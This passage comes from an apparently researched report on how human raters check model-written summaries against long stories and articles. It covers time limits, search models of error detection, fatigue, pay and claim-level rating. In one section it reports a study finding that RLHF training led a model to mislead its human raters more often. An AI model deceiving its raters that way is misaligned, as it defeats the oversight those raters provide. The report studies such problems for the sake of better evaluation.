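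The share of false claims matters a great deal here. If half of the claims were false, as half of the Waterloo articles were irrelevant, an unsuccessful search of any length would be a reason to reject the claim in this model. Most summaries contain far more true claims than false ones, so experiments with an even split may understate how much a time limit harms the search for errors.

A minimum time could still help. A rater who spends three seconds on each claim would probably do better if the form made them wait, as it did Maddalena's workers. Nobody in these experiments tested a minimum time on claims in a summary.

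### Longer sources

Evidence from long texts also suggests that time limits lower accuracy, though it is less tidy. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) tests reading comprehension with four-option questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. Five crowdworkers saw each question first, then had 40 seconds to skim the passage or search it for keywords, and another five seconds to answer after it disappeared. Most of the five were wrong on 49.9% of the questions in the final collection. Other workers read the whole passage with no time limit, and the majority answer of three such readers was right on 93.5% of a sample of the questions.

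Pang and colleagues designed the collection to produce a gap like this. They paid question writers a bonus for questions that hurried workers got wrong and untimed readers got right, and they dropped questions on which untimed readers could not agree. The gap would be smaller for ordinary questions. Still, the result shows that keyword search and skimming can fail badly when the answer depends on several parts of a text.

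The untimed readers took about 50 to 60 minutes to read a passage and answer its 20 questions. That is only about three minutes per question, because one reading served for all 20. A rater who checks 20 claims against one story can save time in the same way, so a formula for checking time has to count the reading separately.

Slightly longer time limits may do little to improve accuracy on material like this. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports only a very small gain in accuracy when the researchers raised a 60-second limit to 90 seconds, after some participants complained that they were short of time. The researchers then tried 120 seconds for half of the questions. Longer limits helped people who had only the passage more than people who also had arguments about the answers to read, and the researchers concluded that time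 was probably not what held back the people with arguments. Alternatively, all of the limits may have been too short for a proper search, in which case an extra 30 seconds would make little difference.

A larger increase in time did help in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026). The 393 participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay giving a reasoned decision, based on a set of documents that differed in relevance, trustworthiness and point of view. Among those who started without a chatbot, the longer limit led to substantially better essays and better recall of the documents. Those who had a chatbot from the start gained little from the extra 20 minutes. Participants wrote essays rather than checking them, but this is the closest randomized comparison to a rater's work with long material because it involved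 several sources and a limit in minutes.

### Three minutes for a long passage

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used a rating task much like checking text against a long source. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested a small model from 2023. The raters were 35 people hired through Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each rater saw a passage from QuALITY, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice of answer with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong.

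In two versions of the experiment, raters misjudged 42.9% and 40.8% of the model's outputs before further training, and 58.5% and 48.2% after it. Guessing between the two possible answers would have produced an error rate of 50%, so even the lower error rates are not far from chance.

The raters used the full three minutes they were allowed. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, that is enough for some 720 words, less than a fifth of an average passage. But Wen and colleagues had no group without a time limit, so it is unknown how many of the errors more time would have prevented. The limit was also the same before and after the model's training, so it can't explain the increase in errors on its own. Pang and colleagues' figure of 93.5% can't be used to estimate the effect of the limit, because it comes from the combined answer of three readers who saw no model's argument,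 while Wen and colleagues counted the errors of individual raters who did.

### How long commercial raters get

A three-minute time limit is not unusual in research or industry. Raters in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) had three minutes to compare a model-written abstract with the real one, and eight to read sections of an article and judge a model's critique of them. Raters can comfortably read two abstracts in three minutes, but eight minutes is much tighter for several sections of an article.

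Published time limits for commercial rating work come from press reports based on raters' accounts. In 2023, Bloomberg reported that contractors sometimes had as little as three minutes to rate answers from Google's chatbot Bard, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. One task in the contractors' training documents was close to a faithfulness check. Workers received a question, Bard's response, and some AI-generated sentences with their sources, and Google warned in its instructions that the material might misrepresent the evidence or add to it. The report does not link the three-minute figure to this task.

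*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a September 2025 Guardian report about a rater at GlobalLogic, one of the outsourcing companies that rate and edit responses from Google's Gemini. About six months after the rater started, the time limit for each task was cut from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes, the rater had to read, fact-check and rate a response of around 500 words, and sometimes more.

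If such a response were as dense as the summary of Mara's story, it would contain about 43 claims. Reading it once takes about two minutes, which leaves roughly 39 seconds per claim in the original half hour, or 18 seconds in the 15 minutes, including any time spent finding and reading sources. Maddalena's crowdworkers did their best work with 25 to 30 seconds per document, and they only had to decide whether the document was relevant.

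## Planning time per claim, per summary and per session

Raters who can take as long as they like spend far more than 18 seconds on a claim. Krishna and colleagues timed freelancers as they checked claims against science fiction stories, and the median was 41.4 seconds per claim. For the first five claims in a summary, it was 115.6 seconds. At that pace, the 20 claims in the summary of Mara's story would take

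5 × 115.6 + 15 × 41.4 = 1,199 seconds

or about 20 minutes. This is very rough. A median hides the occasional claim that takes ten minutes, so the real total is probably higher. The errors were also fairly crude, because Krishna and colleagues had made them by getting names wrong or negating statements. Subtler errors would presumably take longer.

### Counting the reading once

Whether those 20 minutes include reading the story depends on how the researchers measured time. They used a method from *STORIUM* (Akoury, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a study of model-written stories. Workers in that study accepted several items at once, waited a few minutes, and then submitted them in quick succession. Amazon Mechanical Turk's timer therefore overstated the time they spent on each item, showing an average of ten minutes. Akoury and colleagues instead measured the median gap between submissions.

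A rater who reads the whole story before giving a first verdict produces one very long gap followed by ordinary ones, and the long gap barely affects the median. The 41.4 seconds therefore almost certainly exclude any reading done at the start. The 115.6 seconds are harder to interpret, because they include some reading time if raters began checking at once and got to know the story as they went.

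At 240 words a minute, a 5,200-word story takes about 22 minutes to read. If none of the extra time spent on the first five claims was reading, reading the story and checking the claims takes 22 + 20 = 42 minutes. If all of that extra time was reading, each claim takes 41.4 seconds to check, and the total is 22 + 14 = 36 minutes. A sensible first guess for one rater and one summary is therefore about 40 minutes, twice the estimate based on time per claim alone.

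Krishna and colleagues also budgeted reading time separately for a different task, in which raters gave each summary of a biomedical article a single score. They suggested 15 minutes to read the article, five minutes for each of three summaries, and five minutes to compare the scores. If raters read the source once for several summaries, a second summary of Mara's story might need only about 14 minutes, provided the rater still remembers the story well.

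### How the chance of catching an error grows with time

These estimates describe how long raters take when nobody hurries them. To set a time limit, we also need to know how many errors they would miss with less time, which a simple search model can roughly estimate.

Suppose a rater who is checking a false claim has the same small chance, 1/k, of spotting the error in every second, however long they have already looked. They then need k seconds on average. The chance that they still haven't found it after t seconds is (1 − 1/k)^t, which is very close to exp(−t/k) unless k is tiny. So the chance of finding it within t seconds is

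P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/k)

If a summary has n claims and the rater divides a limit of T seconds evenly among them, t is T/n. The table shows the chance of catching one false claim when k is 40 seconds:

| Time limit | Summary with 20 claims | Summary with 40 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 20% | 11% |
| 10 minutes | 53% | 31% |
| 30 minutes | 89% | 68% |

This is only an illustration because nobody has measured k for summaries. Doubling k has the same effect as doubling the number of claims, so the right-hand column also applies to 20 claims whose errors take 80 seconds to find. For crude errors, k may be well under 40 seconds. Krishna and colleagues' raters gave the right verdict on 93% of claims, half of which were false, so they missed at most 14% of the false ones. If they spent 41.4 seconds on each claim, k is 21 seconds or less under the formula.

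The table also applies only if the rater has already read the story. If the 30-minute limit has to cover 22 minutes of reading, the rater has only 25 seconds for each of the 20 claims, and the chance of catching the error falls from 89% to 46%.

### Where the search model comes from, and where it fails

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) traces the formula to the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who published it in 1946 as part of a theory of how searchers find a target. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) describes it as fairly realistic for many military searches but as having definite drawbacks for others.

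The formula only describes a searcher with no memory, who may look in the same place twice. *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets*, a NASA paper on finding things on a screen, treats this as one extreme and an exhaustive search, which covers each place once, as the other. If a memoryless rater needs 40 seconds on average to find an error, an orderly rater working at the same speed covers everything in 40 seconds, and so has a 75% chance of finding it within 30 seconds, compared with 53% for the memoryless rater. With only nine seconds per claim, their chances are nearly equal (23% and 20%), so good search habits can't make up for a very tight limit.

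Researchers who study factory inspection have used similar models for decades. *Measurement of the speed accuracy operating characteristic for visual search* (Drury and Forsman, 1996) describes search as the main part of inspection in which performance depends on the resources a person can give it. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) describes Drury's 1975 model, which adds a second step to search, where the inspector decides whether what they found is a defect. The combined model later predicted hits and false alarms well in airport baggage screening.

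The second step matters for summaries too. Suppose a rater who finds the logbook scene rejects claim 14 only 80% of the time, because the claim seems close enough. With unlimited time, the rater would still catch the error only 80% of the time, and with the 30-minute limit, 0.89 × 0.8 = 71% of the time. Clearer instructions would help this rater more than another ten minutes.

The model also fits claim 14 badly because it is built for errors that the rater is most likely to find early in the search. A careful rater can reject an unsupported claim only after covering nearly the whole story. The chance of success for such claims therefore stays low for a long time and then rises steeply, so short time limits would do more harm than they appear to in the table.

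The formula leaves out false alarms. See and colleagues report that inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and raise false alarms when they have too much. We don't know whether extra time also leads people checking summaries to raise false alarms.

### How much checking is worth the time

A developer could always buy a slightly better check by paying for more minutes. Lijo uses Koopman's formula to work out where to stop. Suppose that a share q of drafts contain one error, that fixing an error the checker finds costs R minutes, and that an error nobody finds costs c minutes of work later on. If it takes K minutes on average to find an error somewhere in the draft, the expected cost of checking for T minutes is

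T + q × [(1 − exp(−T/K)) × R + exp(−T/K) × c]

The cost is lowest when one more minute of checking saves exactly one minute of later work. Setting the derivative to zero gives

T = K × ln(q/q₀), where q₀ = K/(c − R)

If the error rate q is below q₀, checking catches too few errors to justify the time it takes. Above q₀, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of q, so each tenfold increase in the error rate adds the same number of minutes.

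In the summary of Mara's story, 20 claims at 40 seconds each make K 13.3 minutes. Lijo's example has an undetected error costing ten hours and a detected one costing ten minutes. With those costs, q₀ is 13.3/590, or 2.3%, and the results are:

| Summaries with an error | Best checking time | Errors caught | Summaries that still have an error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 minutes | 95% | 2.3% |
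| 5% | 11 minutes | 55% | 2.3% |

A better summarizer makes checking quicker but leaves just as many bad summaries after the check (last column), because the rater sensibly checks less carefully. The final quality improves only when fewer than 2.3% of summaries have an error, and at that rate raters don't check at all.

In the model, a rater who trusts the summarizer too much stops checking too soon. If half of the summaries contain an error but the rater believes that only 5% do, they check each one for 11 minutes instead of 41, and 23% of summaries still have an error afterwards instead of 2.3%. The rater saves about half an hour per summary, but the extra errors add about two hours of later work, so checking time alone is a misleading measure of the rater's performance.

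The logarithm depends on the exponential formula, and Lijo found in simulations that it disappears with other search curves. The result about trust holds for any search curve. A rater who underestimates the error rate checks for the same time or less, and misses at least as many errors.

Lijo tested these ideas on Claude models, which checked nine figures in short financial briefs. The prompt stated the penalty for each lookup and each missed error. When 30% of the briefs had an error but the reviewers were told 3%, they looked up about seven fewer figures and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The results fit the logarithmic rule less well, because almost every reviewer checked either everything or nothing, and only the average number of checks rose smoothly with the error rate. An experiment with human raters would be needed to show whether they follow the rule more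 closely.

### Fatigue within a session

Time estimates for one summary assume a fresh rater. Inspectors gradually lose vigilance, the ability to stay alert during a monotonous task, and See and colleagues cite a recommendation that nobody inspect continuously for more than two hours. At 40 minutes per summary, a rater could check two or at most three summaries of unfamiliar stories in that time. But the two-hour limit comes from inspecting for physical defects, and checking a summary against fiction could be more or less tiring. In the DeepFact pilot, Huang and colleagues noticed people's concentration slipping after only the first several claims.

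The main evidence against fatigue comes from *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), in which 251 people compared pairs of short opinion pieces and chose the one they thought a human had written. All the writers had access to a chatbot, but some had been warned that software would check their text for AI use. The judges picked the unwarned writer's piece 45.9% of the time in the first third of their sessions, 45.7% in the middle third and 46.0% in the last.

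This stability is weak evidence about long checking sessions. The judges made about eight comparisons each, mostly from 150-word previews, and could leave at any time. Only 76 of the 315 sessions ran to the end, so judges who got tired may have left. Their choices were also so close to 50% from the start that accuracy had little room to fall.

Imposing a minimum time does not ensure that judges read the text. The form in the experiment made judges wait ten seconds before they could choose. In a quarter of the comparisons they spent less than 10.6 seconds in total, and their choices in those cases were close to chance.

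### Drift in a rater's own standards

Even an alert rater may judge the same thing differently later on. *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, 2011) measured this using large sets of documents that trained assessors had judged for relevance to a search topic. It compared the judgements given to pairs of near-identical documents in the same list. When at least one of the two had been judged relevant, the judgements differed in 15% to 19% of pairs. On a three-point scale, they differed in up to 24%.

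Two copies of a document were further apart in the list when assessors judged them differently. In one collection of web pages, an average of 213 other documents separated the copies when the verdicts differed, compared with 131 when they matched. The gap was statistically significant in three of the five collections. Assessors were also more consistent if they had recently seen a similar document, which may have reminded them of how they had judged the first copy.

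Scholer and colleagues suggest that assessors forgot their criteria or gradually changed them. Fatigue could also have contributed, but the records don't show when anyone took a break. Scholer and colleagues also found signs of inertia, a tendency to repeat the previous verdict.

For summaries, this suggests keeping all the claims from one summary together, and probably all the summaries of one source. The rater can then reapply a borderline decision, such as whether "he tells her" is close enough, within minutes of first making it. Grouping also saves reading time. However, a rater who has just approved 13 true claims in a row may approve a false 14th out of inertia.

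The best place for a break is therefore between sources, because a rater who stops halfway through Mara's story has to spend time getting back into it. Rereading the instructions after each break should help reduce drift, though nobody seems to have tested this on summaries. It also makes sense to give each rater the summaries in a different order, so that the same model's work doesn't always come last, when raters are tired.

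### When errors are rare

People searching for something also tend to miss it more often when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Lijo cites a 2005 study of it by Wolfe and colleagues. Most of the evidence comes from visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. We don't yet know whether the effect holds for false claims in model-written text. Lijo's experiment can't settle this because it included almost no errors at the lowest error rates.

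In the table of best checking times, the rater misses 5% of errors when half of the summaries contain one, but 45% when only one in 20 does. The rater looks less hard because looking rarely turns up an error, not because they are tired or careless. A real rater who has found nothing wrong in the last ten summaries may well do the same, even if the employer would prefer them not to.

This problem should get worse as summarizers improve and errors become rarer. See and colleagues describe factories where only about one item in a million is defective and human inspection no longer works. Adding claims with deliberate errors might keep raters looking, and telling them roughly how many errors to expect might help too. But a rater who expects more errors may also raise more false alarms.

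### Paying for time or for items

Raters who earn a fixed amount per item have a reason to hurry. Akoury and colleagues paid crowdworkers $0.50 to rate a piece of a model-written story, assuming that each rating would take two minutes, which would pay $15 an hour. The time between submissions showed that most workers did not read the preceding story, which they needed to judge whether the new piece was relevant. Their ratings agreed only slightly better than chance, with kappas between 0.07 and 0.20. When the researchers removed the earlier text and the question about relevance, the kappas for fluency rose from 0.17 to 0.46 and from 0.11 to 0.33.

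Lijo's model helps explain why this happens. The checker in the model cares about the later consequences of a missed error, but a rater paid per item usually doesn't bear them. Suppose half of the summaries have an error and it takes 13.3 minutes on average to find one. A rater who thinks only of their own time will then check only if each missed error costs them more than 13.3/0.5, or about 27 minutes of pay, and a missed error costs them nothing if no one checks the quality of their work.

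Krishna and colleagues paid by the hour instead, at $15 to $20. They gave freelancers a time estimate but paid for the actual time worked. Most finished within the estimate, and some ran over by half an hour to an hour. At those rates, a 40-minute check of 20 claims costs $10 to $13 per rater, so three raters cost $30 to $40 per summary. This high cost is presumably why so many projects pay less and get poorer checks.

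These two cases don't prove that hourly pay produces better work. Krishna and colleagues also screened their raters, keeping only the six of nine applicants who scored at least 85% on a test. Hourly pay rewards slowness, but it removes the strongest reason to skip reading the source, and a small group of tested raters is easy enough to supervise.

Bonuses for accuracy are a possible compromise, but they add pressure. *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions* (Haduong, 2025) found that pressure could either improve or worsen how people used advice from AI. Employers should therefore test a bonus before relying on it, especially if raters also see a model's verdicts.

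### Setting a limit with a pilot

The figures above depend on the texts, the errors and the raters, so anyone planning a large check should first measure them in a small one. Krishna and colleagues estimated the time by doing the task themselves, but researchers who designed a task know what to look for, and their freelancers took longer than estimated. It is safer to time people from the group that will do the real work, and to record their reading time separately from their time on each claim.

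The pilot should include claims with known errors, about as subtle as the real ones, and ideally have no time limit. A time limit can bias the estimate of k. *Search times and probability of detection in time-limited search* (2005), a paper on US Army research, points out that the average time to find a target is shorter when searchers have a limit. Targets that would have taken longer to find are never found, so they aren't counted in the average.

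Suppose raters have 30 seconds for each of 100 false claims, and k is really 40 seconds. They catch about 53 of them, after 13 seconds on average. Taking 13 seconds as k would lead to a limit about a third as long as it should be. The right estimate also counts the time they spent on errors they missed:

(53 × 13 + 47 × 30)/53 ≈ 40 seconds

Once k is known, the time needed per claim to catch a share p of errors is k × ln(1/(1 − p)). If k is 40 seconds, catching 90% of errors takes 92 seconds per claim, or 31 minutes for 20 claims, plus 22 minutes to read the story. The actual limit should be longer, because k is an average and some raters are much slower than others. In baggage screening, See and colleagues report that differences between individuals often mattered far more than anything the experimenters changed. A limit that suits the typical rater will cut off many others before they finish,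 and some of those may be the most careful raters.

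## Splitting the summary into smaller judgements

The time estimates above assume that a rater judges one claim at a time, but most researchers have asked raters for a single judgement of the whole summary. In the survey by Krishna and colleagues, 37 of the 44 papers with human evaluation did this, and only six had people judge sentences or smaller pieces. Claim-level rating replaces one hard judgement with many easier ones, so a rater has less to hold in mind at once. However, a rater who looks at one claim at a time won't see errors in how the claims fit together.

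### From a summary to a list of claims

For a claim-level check, someone has to split the summary into claims and make sure a rater can understand each one. Raters then judge every claim against the source, and the researchers combine the verdicts into a score.

Krishna and colleagues cut sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, then highlighted one clause at a time inside the summary so raters could still read the surrounding text. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a separate list of claims. They told it to replace pronouns with names and, where possible, to include the time, place and cause of each event. Claim 14 in the summary of Mara's story would become "Dorn tells Mara that someone switched the beacon off on purpose."

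This rewriting saves raters from having to work out who "he" is, but any mistake in it affects all of them. If the model wrongly replaces "he" with "Hale", the raters will check a claim that isn't in the summary. *FactReasoner* (2025), a method for checking long answers automatically, tries to prevent this by instructing the model to add nothing, keep the original wording where it can, and leave false statements uncorrected. According to *DecMetrics* (2025), which scores ways of splitting text, errors made while restoring context can cancel out the benefit for automatic checkers, which often infer the context anyway. People who see only a list of claims probably need the names more than automatic checkers do.

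Kim and colleagues checked 100 of the claims GPT-4 extracted and could trace all of them to the summary. In 20 summaries, GPT-4 extracted no claim from 3.8% of the 371 sentences. Most of these were empty statements such as "The narrative unfolds with intrigue, danger, and treacherous encounters", and the rest were minor details. Still, a rater who sees only the claims can't catch an error in a sentence that produced none, so it is safer to show the summary next to the claims.

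The usual score is the share of claims that the source supports. The summary of Mara's story scores 95% because 19 of its 20 claims are supported. Under a stricter rule, one unsupported claim makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, tested automatic checkers on four collections of long documents and found that continuous scores gave a more reliable picture of the checkers than yes-or-no labels did. A simple average gives every claim the same weight, a weakness that Krishna and colleagues acknowledge. Naming the wrong murderer therefore lowers the score no more than getting a detail about a hat wrong.

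### Sentences, clauses or single facts

Krishna and colleagues had raters judge clauses because the sentences in their summaries held too much information for one verdict. They considered using single names and numbers instead but thought it would cost too much.

Other researchers have kept whole sentences. For *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) had three raters judge all 4,190 sentences in 408 summaries of scientific papers and government reports. The raters' agreement had a kappa of 0.52. In the DeepFact study, Huang and colleagues gave raters each sentence word for word, along with the full report, to avoid noise from badly split sentences and to produce labels that future checkers could use however they split the text.

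Splitting a summary can easily produce claims that a rater can't judge. One list of claims in *DecMetrics* contains "She held a role in government" and "The role was under John Major". A rater who sees only the second claim can't tell whose role it is. Another claim, "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape", is neither true nor false. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence on splitting as mixed, because splitting can raise accuracy but also adds noise. The survey found no criterion guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

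Most of this evidence comes from automatic checkers. Nobody seems to have taken summaries with known errors and given them to human raters split into sentences, into clauses and into single facts. A rater checking a sentence with three facts may confirm the first and move on, so it seems sensible to split long sentences and leave short ones alone. Two facts joined by a word like "because" should stay in one claim. Splitting "Mara distrusts Hale because he hid the logbook" gives "Mara distrusts Hale" and "Hale hid the logbook", which may both be true even if she distrusts him for another reason.

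The unit also changes the score. If the 20 claims about Mara's story are spread evenly over ten sentences, the same error gives a score of 95% by claim and 90% by sentence. Scores from studies that use different units are therefore not comparable.

### The experiment behind claim-level rating

The main evidence that claim-level rating works better for long summaries comes from Krishna and colleagues, who collected ratings of the same 120 summaries both as a whole and clause by clause. The summaries, some written by people and the rest by models, covered science fiction stories from SQuALITY and biomedical articles from the PubMed database. Three raters scored each summary as a whole, from 1 to 100 for stories and from 0 to 5 for articles. Three raters also gave every clause a yes-or-no verdict, and each rater's score was their share of yes verdicts.

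Krishna and colleagues then put all the scores on a 100-point scale and calculated how far the three raters of each summary differed. The average standard deviations were:

| Summaries of | Whole-summary rating | Clause-by-clause rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The last row shows the results with copying blocked, because the models had copied much of their text from the articles, which makes a summary easy to check. Without the copying, the advantage of judging individual clauses was much smaller.

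Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, with human-written summaries above the models' for the stories and for the articles with copying blocked. Someone who only wants to know which of three quite different systems is best may not need claim-level rating.

### How much of the gain is averaging

A large part of the drop in spread could come from arithmetic. Suppose three people never open the source and accept each of 20 claims at random, with a probability of 80%. The standard deviation of each person's score is

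√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.089

or 8.9 points. The average spread among only three people would be a little lower, at roughly 6.5 or 8 points depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. People who had read nothing could therefore come close to the 6.8 points in the table.

The three real raters all agreed on 82% of the clauses in the story summaries (kappa 0.74) and 74% of those in the article summaries (kappa 0.53), which is more than they would have by guessing. There are no comparable figures for whole-summary ratings, so these can't show how much splitting helped.

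Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, provide a cleaner view of what averaging does. They built a collection called LongSciVerify, in which three experts judged three sentences from each summary of a scientific article. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

| Articles from | Alpha for single sentences | Alpha after averaging each summary's three verdicts |
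|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly physics) | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| PubMed | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The raters, the sentences and the verdicts are the same in both columns, so the averaging alone raised the agreement.

The whole-summary scale for articles also exaggerates disagreement, because each step on its range of 0 to 5 is worth 20 points out of 100. If two raters give a summary 4 and the third gives it 5, their spread is at least 9 points, which is more than the average spread for clauses.

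The clause ratings and whole-summary ratings also came from different people. For the stories, the whole-summary scores came from an earlier study, whose raters had helped to create SQuALITY. For the articles, Krishna and colleagues hired new people to rate whole summaries, because judging clauses might have influenced the first group. Two of the new raters had doctorates in biomedical fields. The clause raters also saw highlighted passages from the source, which may have led them to the same evidence.

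Still, averaging removes real noise, and one result suggests that the clause scores are more informative. Krishna and colleagues measured how well human scores of article summaries correlated with automatic metrics. The uncertainty in the correlation caused by differences between raters fell from 0.35 to 0.15 with clause scores. Since stretching or shrinking a scale doesn't change a correlation, the clause raters seem to have told better summaries from worse ones more consistently.

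None of this measures accuracy, because raters can agree on a wrong verdict. Krishna and colleagues' raters were 93% accurate in a separate test, but nobody in that test rated whole summaries for comparison.

### Small tasks in other kinds of work

In experiments, people made fewer mistakes when work was split into small pieces, though the work was much simpler than checking summaries. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) gave each of 110 people one of three tasks to do both whole and in pieces. Some added up ten prices on a receipt, first as a single task and separately one price at a time with a running total on the screen. Others sorted seven lines of numbers, both all at once and by comparing two at a time. The rest transcribed 30 seconds of speech, both in one go and in five short clips.

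People made fewer errors with the small pieces in all three tasks. In the researchers' statistical model, the share of wrong totals on uninterrupted receipts fell from about 10% to 5%. On average, 77% of people found the small version easier. The small version took longer for receipts and sorting, but not significantly longer for transcription, perhaps because people already paused the recording as they went.

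Cheng and colleagues suggest that the small steps kept on screen what people would otherwise have had to remember. That should also help a rater with 20 claims, but a receipt is well suited to splitting because its total depends only on the ten prices. Cheng and colleagues also point out that splitting may not help when a person can easily hold the whole task in memory, which is a reason not to cut a short sentence into four facts.

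### How mistakes add up across claims

As the first section showed, a rater who is 93% accurate on each claim has only a 23% chance of getting all 20 right, if the mistakes are independent. How much this matters depends on how the researchers combine the verdicts.

The strict rule produces many false alarms. The invented rater from the first section marks 3% of good claims as wrong. If this rater checks a faithful summary with 20 claims, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.97^20, or 46%, so the rule would label nearly half of such summaries unfaithful.

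The same rater's errors barely change the average. The rater accepted 1,883 of 2,000 claims, or 94.2%, when 95% were actually good. The two figures are close because the false alarms and the missed errors nearly cancel out. A developer who sees only the average can't tell that the rater missed 40 of the 100 false claims.

Many researchers use three raters and go with the majority. If three raters like this one make independent mistakes, at least two of them will flag a good claim only 0.26% of the time, and a perfect summary will get a false alarm about 5% of the time. But at least two will flag a false claim only 65% of the time, barely better than the 60% for one rater. A majority vote therefore removes most false alarms but leaves most missed errors in place. Subbiah and colleagues found a similar pattern: their majority vote found genuine errors but missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries.

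If missed errors are the main worry, it is better to recheck every claim that any of the three raters flags. Together they would flag about 94% of the false claims and about 9% of the good ones, so someone would have to recheck about 260 claims in a batch of 2,000. Real raters tend to miss the same subtle errors, so the true catch rate would be lower. Whole-summary ratings don't allow this kind of recheck, because a score of 70 doesn't show which claims to recheck.

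### Rating only some of the claims

Judging every claim is expensive, so Krishna and colleagues tested whether raters could judge a random sample. They took the verdicts they already had, kept a random half for each rater and summary, and compared the resulting scores with the full ones. The rank correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores put the summaries in the same order, was between 0.78 and 0.89. (They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the order is identical.)

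The correlation is slightly inflated because each half is part of the full set it was compared with. The spread between raters rose by 30% to 40%, close to the 41% increase (a factor of √2) expected from averaging half as many independent verdicts. For articles, when raters judged 30% of the clauses or fewer, their scores varied more than whole-summary ratings did.

Halving the number of claims also saves less time than halving the work would, because the rater still has to read the whole story. In the lower estimate from the previous section, a rater needs 22 minutes to read Mara's story and 14 to check 20 claims, so checking only 10 saves seven of the 36 minutes, or about a fifth.

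A sample is fine for comparing systems that make many errors, but it is a poor way to find a rare one. A rater who judges half of the claims never sees a lone false claim half of the time. Krishna and colleagues gave each rater a different half, which helps. For raters who catch 60% of the false claims they see, the chances of catching claim 14 are:

| Claims judged | One rater | At least one of three raters |
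|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 60% | 94% |
| A different random half each | 30% | 66% |

Krishna and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that it didn't affect the systems of the time, which made many errors. This argument has weakened as models have improved. In Kim and colleagues' study a year later, readers marked only 2% of the claims by the best model, Claude 3 Opus, as unfaithful, and another 7% as partly supported.

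Huang and colleagues sampled claims by importance and risk rather than at random. They scored each sentence of a research report from 1, for irrelevant text, to 5, for a claim the main argument fails without. They then set a quota for each level, for example 40% of the sample from level 5 and none from level 1. Within each level, a sentence was more likely to be picked if an automatic checker had marked it as doubtful.

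Suppose a rater will judge ten of the 20 claims about Mara's story, and that, for simplicity, importance doesn't affect which claims are chosen. An automatic checker flags four claims, including claim 14, and each flagged claim is three times as likely to be picked in any draw as an unflagged one. Claim 14 then has about an 80% chance of being in the sample, compared with 50% if all claims were equally likely to be picked. But if the checker flags four other claims and misses claim 14, its chance falls to about 40%. This method therefore helps most with errors that software can flag, and it makes the rater less likely to see a subtle error that the checker misses.

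A sample like this also makes the summary look worse than it is. With claim 14 flagged, an average of 0.8 of the ten sampled claims are false, which suggests an error rate of 8% when the true rate is 5%. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each claim by one divided by its chance of selection. A random sample is therefore simpler for ranking systems, while a risk-based one is better for finding errors on a limited budget. If a single false claim would do real harm, as in a summary of a patient's records, raters should judge every claim.

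### Making the source easier to handle

Splitting the summary doesn't shorten the source, so Kim and colleagues hired people who had already read it. They found 14 readers through Upwork who had between them read 26 recent books, and had five models summarize each book. The books averaged about 121,000 tokens, or roughly 90,000 words, which would take more than six hours to read. The readers judged 3,158 claims and supplied quotations from the book as evidence for nearly all of them.

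For two of the books, the researchers found a second reader. The two readers gave the same verdict on 91.3% of 115 claims. Chance alone would have produced about 77% agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.62. Individual readers were also consistent, giving the same label to equivalent claims in the first and last summaries of a book in all 46 cases the researchers checked.

Although the readers already knew the books, each still took about 11 hours to judge five summaries, or more than five minutes per claim, and earned $200. They probably spent much of this time finding quotations. One reader could tell at once whether a broad claim was true but struggled to find a passage that proved it. The study had no raters who were new to the books, so it can't show how much familiarity improved accuracy.

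Bishop and colleagues showed their experts only the two passages that software rated most similar to each summary sentence. This makes the task much lighter, and it probably raises agreement because everyone sees the same evidence. But if the support for a sentence is elsewhere in the article, careful experts will all wrongly mark it as unsupported. The experts also judged only three sentences per summary. If a nine-sentence summary contained one false sentence, the sample would miss it two thirds of the time.

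A third approach is to produce the summary in stages. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used a model to summarize short sections of a book, then summarize those summaries, until one remained. A person can judge each stage against a short text instead of a whole novel, and models trained on the lower stages save people time on the higher ones. However, an error in an early summary can carry into later ones. If a section summary wrongly has Dorn telling Mara about the beacon, claim 14 in the final summary will match it, and only someone who checks the story itself will notice the mistake.

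### Errors that no single claim contains

A summary can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Suppose Mara finds the logbook entry and then accuses Hale of switching off the beacon. A summary might read: "Mara accuses Hale of sabotage. She finds a logbook entry about the breaker." Both claims are supported, but most readers would conclude that she accused Hale without evidence.

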